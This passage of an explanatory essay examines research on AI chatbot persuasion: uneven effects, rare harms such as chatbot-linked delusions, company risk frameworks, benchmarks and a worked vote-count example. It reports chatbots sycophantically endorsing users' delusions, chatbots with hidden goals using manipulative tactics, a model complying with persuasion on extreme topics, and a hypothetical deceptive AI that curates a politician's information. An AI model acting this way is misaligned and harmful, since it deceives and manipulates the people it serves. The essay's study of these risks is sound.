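Equal spread in the two groups doesn't show that the chat affected everyone equally. If both groups had an SD of 10, the individual effects could all be identical or could have an SD as high as 20. If the chat mostly moved people who would otherwise have drifted downwards, its effects could be very uneven without widening the distribution. The calculation that gave 81 rules out this possibility by assuming that the persuaded tenth is random.

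### Opponents who changed sides

The bounds are more useful for yes-or-no outcomes. In the comparison with expert humans, 48% of the participants who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with the AI. To know how many of them changed because of the AI, researchers would need the share who would have changed after a neutral conversation. The table shows the bounds for three invented values of that share.

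| Opponents who would switch after a neutral chat | Fewest won over by the AI | Most won over by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43% | 48% |
| 15% | 33% | 48% |
| 25% | 23% | 48% |

In the middle row, 48% of opponents switched with the AI and 15% switched without it, so the AI must have won over at least 33 in every 100. It would have won over 48 only if it had also kept all 15 who would have switched anyway from switching. That is hard to believe, so the true figure is probably close to 33.

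Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI had an advantage of 16.5 percentage points over human persuaders among initial opponents, with a confidence interval from 12.9 to 20.1. That estimate implies that at least about one in six initial opponents who talked with the AI came to support its side and would not have done so after talking with a human. This follows from the two group averages alone, without any assumption about how each person would have answered after the other conversation.

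Velez and colleagues found that the openly persuasive chat about basic income had an average effect of 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no vote. By the same reasoning, the chat changed the answers of at least 21 in every 100 people. An average effect on votes always gives a minimum count of the people affected, which an average effect on a rating scale does not.

Crossing the midpoint can take only a small shift, however, so the 48% doesn't show how far the AI moved these people.

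### Which groups moved more

Researchers most often look for uneven persuasion by comparing the average effect in different groups. People within each group were randomly assigned to treatment or control, so the group's average effect is as trustworthy as the overall one, though less precise.

In the Massachusetts trial, strong opponents of the psychedelics measure moved by 14.8 points and strong supporters by only 5.6. The limits of the scale can't explain the difference, because supporters above 80 had most of the scale below them. The difference of 9.3 points is barely distinguishable from chance, with a confidence interval from about zero to 18.6. A separate question about legalising psychedelics gives clearer evidence of a difference, with opponents moving by 17.2 points and supporters by 5.1.

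The two groups also heard opposite arguments. Opponents may have been more open to persuasion, or the case for the measure may have been better. Neither strong supporters nor strong opponents used the other group's chatbot, so the trial can't separate these explanations.

Lin and colleagues searched for other differences with a causal forest. This method repeatedly splits participants by characteristics such as age or income, keeps the splits that separate people with large effects from people with small ones, and averages the results over many rounds. They found the patterns in one part of the data and estimated the effects in another, which reduces the risk of mistaking chance variation for a real pattern.

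*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* found smaller effects across its experiments among people who were more politically involved, and larger effects among people who trusted AI, according to the summary in its peer review file. The chatbots still had a detectable effect on people who were very involved and on people who had little trust in AI. Older participants moved somewhat less, and the researchers found no evidence of differences by gender, education or race.

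The result for involvement fits Zaller's account, in which people who follow politics closely are better at rejecting arguments they dislike. But the analysis is weaker evidence than the main results. A referee objected that an earlier draft treated it as confirmation of the researchers' expectations, and the published supplement labels it exploratory. The Canadian forest used fewer than 800 participants to sort people by 19 characteristics. Trust in AI was the most important characteristic in Canada, but age was the most important in Poland. The researchers also didn't assign trust at random, so people who trust AI may be easier to persuade for some other reason.

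Other studies have also found few reliable markers of persuadable people:

- In the eight-week basic income experiment, the estimated effects of stealth persuasion were larger among the heaviest users of the chatbot and among people who had used AI moderately before the study. Velez and colleagues could not statistically distinguish most of their subgroups from one another.
- Hackenburg and colleagues checked 49 subgroups for the AI's lead over human persuaders, which ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points. Of 14 characteristics, only two clearly changed the lead. It was smaller among people who already agreed with the policy and among people who knew more about the issue.
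- *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that a questionnaire designed to measure susceptibility to persuasion predicted little about who changed their answers. People who enjoy thinking hard resisted more, by about 4 percentage points per SD of that trait. Expertise in physics, logic or probability did not help.

When people's characteristics predict little about how they respond, people may respond alike, or they may respond very differently for reasons that no questionnaire has measured.

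### Why similar averages don't prove similar people

The best evidence that political persuasion works about equally on everyone comes from advertising. Coppock and colleagues designed their study of 2016 campaign advertisements to test whether small average effects hide large effects that cancel out. They compared effects among Democrats, Republicans and independents, inside and outside battleground states, and across different kinds of advertisements.

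The differences were small. The researchers estimated that the true effects on candidate ratings, measured separately by party and type of state, had a standard deviation of 0.15 points on a five-point scale, or about 4 points on a 0–100 scale. Formal tests found more variation than chance would explain in only one of four analyses. Democrats responded more to advertisements for their own side (0.106 points) than to those for the other side (−0.026), but Republicans responded about equally to both.

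This is strong evidence that the advertisements didn't win over one party while repelling the other, because the party averages would then have differed. Coppock and colleagues also concluded that effectiveness "does not vary greatly from person to person", but their comparisons of groups can't establish that. If an advertisement moved one in ten Democrats and one in ten Republicans by 30 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average effect would be three points in both parties.

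Comparing spreads would have been a better test of that claim, but not a sensitive one in this study. The researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics but not for an earlier rating of the same candidate, so most of the variation between people would have remained. They also acknowledged that they had not measured several traits that might matter. One was need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys hard thinking, the trait that predicted resistance in the AI assistant experiments.

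Researchers could use chatbot experiments that measure opinions twice and include a control conversation to learn more about whether the average hides large changes in some people. The data needed to compare spreads and quantiles already exist, but reports on these experiments have focused on averages and subgroups.

### Harm too rare to show up in an experiment

Comparing spreads can detect strong effects on one person in ten, but not on one in 1,000. If a chatbot moved one person in 1,000 by the full 100 points of the scale, the average would rise by a tenth of a point.

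Researchers could instead look for extreme cases directly, but finding none would not rule out a rare harm. If a harm affects a share *p* of people, the chance that none of *n* participants suffers it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rate of one in 1,000 and 3,000 participants, that chance is about 5%. Finding no cases among 3,000 people therefore rules out only rates above about one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level.

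When a study finds no cases, the highest plausible rate is about 3 divided by the number of participants, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. The table applies it to studies with no cases. The last column uses the 900 million weekly ChatGPT users that OpenAI reported in February 2026.

| Participants, none harmed | Highest plausible rate | Equivalent among 900 million users |
|---|---|---|
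| 300 | 1 in 100 | 9 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 900,000 |
| 77,000 | 1 in 26,000 | 35,000 |

The last row uses the sample size of the British study of political issues, the largest of the persuasion experiments. Even a study that large could not rule out a harm affecting tens of thousands of users. The rule also assumes that researchers would notice a case. The persuasion experiments asked about policies, candidates and donations, so they might have missed a participant who developed a serious problem a month later.

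Harms that also occur without chatbots are even harder to study, because a few cases among chatbot users might have happened anyway. If one person in 10,000 would develop a condition without chatbots and chatbots doubled the rate, an experiment would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

### Chatbots and delusional beliefs

The rare harm that has received the most attention is delusion, a false belief held firmly despite clear evidence against it. News reports have described people who became convinced, after long conversations with chatbots, that they had made a scientific breakthrough or that the AI was conscious. Many call this "AI psychosis".

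Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose psychotic symptoms had worsened with chatbot use. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these cases. It seemed to have set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases.

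The 0.013% is a rough guide to how often clinicians recorded such cases, and many patients may never have mentioned their chatbot. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of its weekly users. Bergson and colleagues described the two figures as similar, but OpenAI's is about five times as large and counts users who show possible signs in a given week, whatever the cause. It can therefore include people with psychosis who use chatbots for the same reasons as everyone else.

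*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to a support group, the Human Line Project. Half came from the person affected and half from relatives, partners or friends. Clinicians found descriptions of delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the beliefs. Over half of all the reports described social isolation, and four described a death by suicide.

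These reports show that people have suffered serious harm while using chatbots heavily. They can't show how common such harm is, because everyone who wrote in believed that a chatbot had harmed someone. Morrin and colleagues also state that the reports are not evidence that chatbots caused the harm. When clinicians judged whether a short account described a delusion, they gave the same answer in only 71% of cases.

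*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined about 391,000 messages from 19 people. A review of the field, *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026), reports that more than 70% of the chatbots' messages in those logs were sycophantic, meaning that they flattered or agreed with the user. Conversations tended to continue longer after the chatbot endorsed a delusion. Because all 19 people had been through a delusional episode, the logs can't show how often the same flattery leaves other users unharmed.

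### Whether the chatbot was the cause

A chatbot could plausibly cause delusions by repeatedly agreeing with a user. The user mentions an odd suspicion, the chatbot agrees, the user becomes more confident and says something stronger, and the chatbot agrees again. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models this process mathematically and finds that it can happen even to a simulated user who weighs evidence perfectly rationally. The researchers varied how sycophantic the simulated chatbot was, which showed that sycophancy caused the spiral within the model. This means the mechanism could work, but it doesn't establish that the mechanism explains the real cases.

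The other explanation is that people who were already becoming ill talked to a chatbot about their delusions, which might have developed in much the same way without it. According to *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), the evidence has not yet distinguished between these explanations. Even a reply that encourages a delusion might do no more harm than one that contradicts it, because contradicting people's delusions often doesn't work.

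As with the missing rating, nobody can observe how a particular patient would have fared without the chatbot, and here the stakes are much higher. One case in Augustin and colleagues' review comes close to a before-and-after test, because the patient relapsed after going back to the chatbot. But the patient had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication, which could have caused the relapse by itself.

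The timing of the reports is suggestive but has the same weakness. In Morrin and colleagues' data, reported harms clustered in mid-2025, soon after OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. In the Vanderbilt records, 24 of the 28 cases date from after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. But chatbot use was growing quickly, OpenAI introduced memory across conversations in the same month as the sycophantic update, and the support group only began collecting reports in August 2025.

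The evidence best fits the view that chatbots make symptoms worse in some vulnerable people, since that is how clinicians described most of the Vanderbilt cases. We still don't know how often this happens, or whether chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. More case reports won't answer either question. A company could learn more by randomly giving users a more or less agreeable version of its chatbot and comparing how many later showed signs of a crisis. However, it would need very many users and could not ethically use a version it believed to be dangerous.

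### Who is missing from survey panels

The rule of three also works only if participants resemble the people at risk. Hackenburg and colleagues used Prolific to recruit adults who spoke fluent English and chose to take part. They excluded people who failed a check on whether they were engaging with the task. Someone in the middle of a psychotic episode is unlikely to sign up for a paid survey, pass such a check and finish the questionnaire.

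The adult survey panels used in these experiments exclude children. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to a London emergency department with hallucinations and delusions of grandeur. Over the previous three months, she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, which had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and had not been sleeping, either of which could have contributed. At least 13 of the 185 reports to the Human Line Project concerned people under 18.

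The experiments also did not test the kind of chatbot use that the reports describe. Among the people in Morrin and colleagues' data who said how long they had been using a chatbot, the median was 12 months, while the typical conversation in the expert comparison lasted 14 minutes. Participants did not choose which policy to discuss, and the chatbot argued against many of their views instead of agreeing with them.

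These gaps could bias estimates of the average effect and of rare, severe harm in opposite directions. Lin and colleagues suggested that people who join survey panels and choose studies about AI may be easier to persuade than others. If so, the experiments overstate the average effect on the public. But the people most at risk of rare, severe harm are the least likely to take part, so experiments that found no such harm would understate the danger.

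## Whether risk assessments should use average effects

Before releasing a new model, the largest AI companies test whether it could help someone cause serious harm, for example by making a weapon or breaking into a computer system. Some also test whether it could manipulate people. Randomised experiments can measure persuasion fairly directly, but there is no consensus on how large an average shift in opinion would make a model too dangerous to release.

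### How companies and regulators treat persuasion

OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories in its Preparedness Framework, the company's main policy on severe risks. The others were cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously, and the company graded all four from low to critical.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits the framework to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who suggested that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

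Persuasion is clearly measurable. It fits the last criterion less well because most shifts in opinion fade. An election result, however, stands even if voters later change their minds. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI left persuasion out because the company was worried only about "mundane and reversible" effects, and that later models may cause worse ones.

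OpenAI now has a second policy document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with a California law and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, as one of four systemic risks. It describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability for each of the other three risks, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. The framework's examples of severe harm are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage from a single incident, neither of which is a natural measure of the harm from a manipulated election.

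In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework for severe risks. Under the current version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to result in severe harm. The framework does not define "substantially" numerically. It advises against very costly security measures for such models, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

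xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes harmful manipulation among the abilities the company assesses. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but made no commitments about them because it thought the ability was still too poorly understood. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, took part in the large British study of political issues by Hackenburg and colleagues, which compared the average effects of 19 models but did not propose a limit.

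Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The experiments measure changes in opinion instead, and a change of several points in someone's opinion of a tax does not show that anyone has suffered such harm.

### A test with an unpublished threshold

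Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tested one model for manipulation. Of the 610 British participants, 421 talked with a chatbot told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the same position. The researchers measured changes in belief and whether people would sign a petition or donate to a relevant cause.

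The chatbot was more effective than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more effective than a chatbot based on the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind concluded that the results did not come near its alert threshold, the point at which it looks more closely at whether a model may be approaching the critical level. The company did not publish the threshold, so outsiders can't check how near the model came.

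Publishing the threshold wouldn't make the result easy to compare with others, because the company reports odds ratios. The odds of changing sides are the number of people who change divided by the number who don't, and an odds ratio of 2 means these odds are twice as high with the chatbot as with the flashcards. At that ratio, if 10% of flashcard readers change sides, 18% of chatbot users do. If 40% of flashcard readers change sides, 57% of chatbot users do. The same odds ratio can therefore represent a gain of 8 percentage points or 17.

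The flashcards are also persuasive, so the comparison measures how much more persuasive the chatbot is than one-sided reading. Most of the experiments in earlier sections used a neutral conversation as the control, and their effects would be smaller if measured against flashcards.

The study was also too small to show much about progress between models. Even if 421 people had talked with each model, the researchers would have needed a difference of about 10 percentage points on a yes-or-no outcome to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Several smaller improvements in a row could each be reported as "no significant difference".

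Google DeepMind's rules also let it set a new threshold if a model reaches the current one but the company judges that the risks remain acceptable and the critical level is still distant. That could be sensible, since an early threshold is partly a guess. But as long as the number is secret, nobody outside the company can tell whether it was changed for good reasons or for convenience.

### What averages do well

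An average effect from a randomised experiment shows what the conversation caused. Other researchers can repeat the measurement, and if several models argue about the same issues with similar people, the averages show which model persuades best. Chen and colleagues designed their 2026 benchmark to make this comparison.

The researchers' August 2025 experiment, described earlier, compared four models with campaign videos. In November they ran another with 6,157 participants and newer versions of three of the models. The issues were again the minimum wage and college tuition for immigrants, but this time each chatbot argued against the participant's view. The researchers measured how much the chat raised the share of people who agreed with the chatbot's side. They report the results in "scale points", but these are percentage points.

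Claude had the largest overall effect in both experiments and Grok the smallest. In November, the effects were 18.7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. The order was the same on both issues. If a company released a model with twice these effects, the average would be a clear sign that something had changed, which the company could not learn from reading conversations or counting complaints.

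However, the numbers are comparable only within each experiment. Grok 4 was tested in both, and its effect on the immigration question fell from 18.8 percentage points in August to 12.0 in November. The drop probably came from a change in the design. In August, Grok argued for the policy with everyone, while in November it argued for the policy with opponents and against it with supporters, who were harder to move. A developer that tests a new model with a new design can't tell whether a change in the average comes from the model or the design.

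### How hard the model is trying

The ranking also depends on what the researchers tell the chatbot. Chen and colleagues told half of the chatbots simply to persuade and the other half to persuade with information.

| Model, November 2025 | Plain instruction | Information instruction | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
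| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

*Effect in percentage points, across both issues.*

GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with one instruction and the least persuasive with the other. The standard errors are about 2 to 5 points, so the exact order is uncertain, but the August experiment had a similar result, with GPT-4.1 second of four with the plain instruction and last with the information instruction.

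If a regulator set a limit of 15 percentage points, GPT-5 would be well over or well under it depending on a few lines of instructions. The combined figure is a poor compromise, because a campaign that wanted to persuade voters would try several instructions and use whichever worked best. With the most effective instructions, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both have effects of just over 20 points, even though their combined figures differ by three points.

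Assessors can reduce this problem by testing many instructions and reporting the largest effect. The largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, so they should test that instruction again with new participants. Even then, a determined user might achieve a larger effect, for example by training a model specifically to persuade. OpenAI treats the results of such testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and assessors should treat persuasion scores the same way.

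### Exposure, action and rare harm

Velez and colleagues conclude from their basic income experiment that risk evaluations should measure how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use, as well as how persuasive it is. An average effect from paid conversations doesn't measure this exposure, because the experiment arranges it. Relying on averages is reasonable before release, when a company can't know how people will use a model. But exposure becomes measurable soon after release, and the company has the data.

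This partly supports OpenAI's preference for monitoring. Monitoring can show how often a chatbot argues for a candidate, or that a foreign government is using it to write propaganda. It can't show whether anyone changed their mind, because it has no control group. A company would need both monitoring and controlled experiments to estimate the effect on an electorate.

Average effects on opinions can also miss effects on behaviour, as the petition experiments showed, so assessments should measure both. Akbulut and colleagues did this in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, and found that the effects on opinions and behaviour often differed. In conversations about dietary supplements, a chatbot instructed to manipulate people changed which product they preferred, but had no detectable effect on whether they would pay for a trial or consult an adviser.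 In conversations about investment funds, the chatbots changed both people's choice of fund and their willingness to stake a bonus on it.

The results also differed by country. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India responded differently from those in the UK or the US. The pre-release assessment of Gemini 3 Pro relied on British participants, so it may be a poor guide to the model's effects elsewhere.

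Rare, severe harm is harder to measure in an experiment, because even very large experiments would probably miss it. Average effects are unsuited to detecting it, and a low average is no evidence that a model is safe for someone vulnerable to delusions. Companies need a separate system for finding and investigating such cases, whatever they decide about persuasion.

### Models that don't exist yet

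*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay about AI systems far more capable than people, predicts that a future AI will be a trusted adviser that has been right many times before and controls much of the information a person sees. The essay argues that it is a mistake to imagine AI persuasion as a salesman trying to convince someone.

Its main example is a politician whose AI falsely reports that a long-serving human adviser is disloyal. The AI has previously given good advice that the politician regretted ignoring. Over a month, a think-tank report, messages from constituents and a remark by the chief of staff all seem to support the accusation, but the AI has influenced each of them. When the politician asks for the case against the accusation, the AI supplies weak arguments. It may not need to lie often, since it can emphasise some true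 evidence and leave out the rest.

The average effect of a ten-minute chat would be weak evidence about the danger of persuasion through long-standing trust. Retesting each new model is the usual remedy for outdated results, but it would help here only if this kind of persuasion and persuasion in short chats improved together.

The scenario depends on strong assumptions, including that the AI is deliberately deceptive and that nobody has taken precautions. The basic income experiment gives some reason for doubt, since the chatbot's passing remarks had little effect even though users had four weeks to get to know it. But those users relied on it for everyday tasks, not for decisions in which it had proved better than any human adviser.

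Researchers could test part of the idea by giving people a useful assistant for several weeks, then having it recommend a wrong but harmless answer on a set date. They could compare the share of these people who follow the recommendation with the share among people who had just started using the assistant. The difference would measure how much earned trust adds to persuasion.

### Informing people and manipulating them

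A high persuasion score may be good, which is the most basic objection to using the score to assess risk. A chatbot that corrects a false belief about a vaccine and one that frightens people away from it could have average effects of the same size in opposite directions. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) introduces Google DeepMind's research with a similar pair of examples.

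Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by how each works. Rational persuasion has open goals and gives people facts and sound reasons that they can examine. Manipulation bypasses or weakens people's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. On this view, manipulation is wrong even when it fails, because it disregards a person's right to think a decision through. The researchers call this "process harm". If the manipulation succeeds and the person ends up worse off, it also causes "outcome harm".

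To measure process harm, the researchers used another language model to search the chatbots' replies on public policy for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. They had given some chatbots a hidden goal and told them to use such tactics. They had given others a hidden goal but told them not to deceive people or make things up.

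Chatbots instructed to manipulate used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of their replies, compared with 8.8% for the other chatbots. Both kinds of chatbot changed opinions on policy more than flashcards did, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two. A persuasion score based on these results would therefore not clearly reflect the more than threefold increase in manipulative tactics. Across the studies, how often a chatbot used these tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded.

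A rate of 8.8% per reply can mean a much higher rate per conversation. If the tactics occurred at random, more than a third of conversations with five replies would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower, since the tactics are likely to cluster in particular conversations.

A count of these tactics can also miss manipulation. None of the eight covers making false claims, so a chatbot that invented statistics could still score low. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive settings in the British study made chatbots less accurate, which suggests that manipulation through false claims matters at least as much as appeals to fear. Every persuasive chatbot in the DeepMind studies also concealed its goal, so even a reply that used none of the eight tactics did not meet the researchers' own definition of rational persuasion.

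### Comparing chatbots with citizens' discussions

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose a different standard, under which chatbots' influence is more likely to be legitimate if it changes opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll does. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens read balanced material, discuss an issue in small groups and question competing experts. Researchers survey them before and after. People can accept this standard without agreeing on which policies are right.

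The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. They had 4,088 people each talk with one of six models. Three-quarters discussed the proposals and the rest talked about travel. The researchers instructed the chatbots to act as discussion partners, not to persuade, so the experiment is closer to ordinary use than most.

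Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chats. This pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, and it did not appear among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects on opinions, although participants rated the conversations quite differently.

The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the polls, but it was almost unchanged after the chats with chatbots. The spread of opinions grew slightly after the chats, though not significantly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may agree with users more than a stranger from the other party would, but they did not test this.

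The benchmark is a useful check for political bias, since a model that consistently moved people away from the poll results would deserve investigation. It can't show that a model is honest, because a chatbot that lied in support of those results would score well. A chatbot that told people about important events since the polls might score badly, and the researchers advise looking into differences from the poll results case by case.

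### Whether a model will agree to persuade

A model that persuades well is less dangerous if it refuses to persuade for harmful purposes. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, tested whether models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never did, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, even though the requests used no tricks to get around its safeguards.

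This partly reverses what average effects suggest. Claude was the most persuasive model in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed below Google DeepMind's alert threshold for manipulation. The results are compatible because one test measures what happens when a model tries to persuade and the other measures whether it tries.

Refusals give little protection in ordinary politics, though. In the November experiment, the chatbots argued their assigned side on immigration and the minimum wage in all but one conversation, where Claude discussed both sides. They shouldn't necessarily refuse, either, since arguing for a higher minimum wage is a normal part of democracy.

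### Assessing a model with an 8-point effect

Suppose a company tests a new model and finds that a persuasive conversation moves people 8 points more on a 0–100 scale than a neutral one does. The company's limit is 10 points, so the model passes.

An assessor who is worried about elections needs to know how many votes the model could change. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, each scale point corresponded to roughly one percentage point of stated votes, so 8 points is about 8 votes per 100 conversations. The number gained for one side is then:

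votes = voters × share reached × net direction × 0.08 × share of the effect that lasts

Net direction is the share of conversations that favour one side minus the share that favour the other. In the starting case, the model talks with 5% of voters and always favours the same side, and a third of the effect lasts until the election. The assessor has decided in advance that 1,000 votes per million would be too many. The table changes one assumption at a time.

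| Assumption | Votes gained per million voters | Too many? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,333 | Yes |
| Reaches 2% of voters | 533 | No |
| Reaches 25% of voters | 6,667 | Yes |
| 60% of conversations favour one side, 40% the other | 267 | No |
| 14% of the effect lasts | 560 | No |
| All of the effect lasts, because people vote straight away | 4,000 | Yes |

The model is the same in every row. The fourth row assumes, perhaps wrongly, that it argues equally well for both sides. In the November experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over 26.2% of opponents when it argued for a policy, but only 11.8% of supporters when it argued against one. If half the public supported each policy and Claude argued against each person's view, support would rise by about 7 percentage points, even though Claude argued for each side equally often. The two groups contained different people, so Chen and colleagues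 can't tell whether the difference comes from the model, the participants or the issues.

The calculation also leaves out how the effect is distributed across people. In the starting case, the model reaches 50,000 people per million voters. The average effect would be the same if it moved all of them by 8 points or only 5,000 of them by 80 points. An assessor concerned about radicalisation would care far more about the second possibility.

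Accuracy matters even though a chatbot could change the same number of votes with few or many false claims. Suppose it makes 37 factual claims per conversation, as the AI did in the comparison with expert humans. If 5% are false, the starting case produces about 90,000 false statements per million voters. If 30% are false, it produces about 550,000, and people would have much better reason to object. An assessor might even count the first result as a benefit if most of the voters who changed their minds did so after learning something true.

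The 10-point limit can therefore allow a dangerous use and block a harmless one. The 8-point model passes, but a company that used it to argue openly for one candidate with a quarter of voters would gain that candidate 6,667 votes per million voters. The limit would block a 12-point model from a debate-practice app that reached 0.5% of voters, where it would gain one side only 200 votes per million even if every conversation favoured that side.

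The effect also depends on how the model tries to persuade users. If the company with a quarter of voters used passing remarks instead of open arguments, the basic income experiment suggests that the average effect across all users, including those who never see a remark, would be about a tenth as large. The gain would fall to about 670 votes per million, below the assessor's limit.

Lowering the limit doesn't solve the problem. To keep the gain under 1,000 votes per million when a quarter of voters hear open arguments for one side, the average effect would have to be below 1.2 points. The best-known models in the large British study had effects of 8.6 to 11.8 points, so all of them would fail. A limit that strict would no longer separate more dangerous models from less dangerous ones, and the decision would depend on who uses the model, for what purpose and with how many people.
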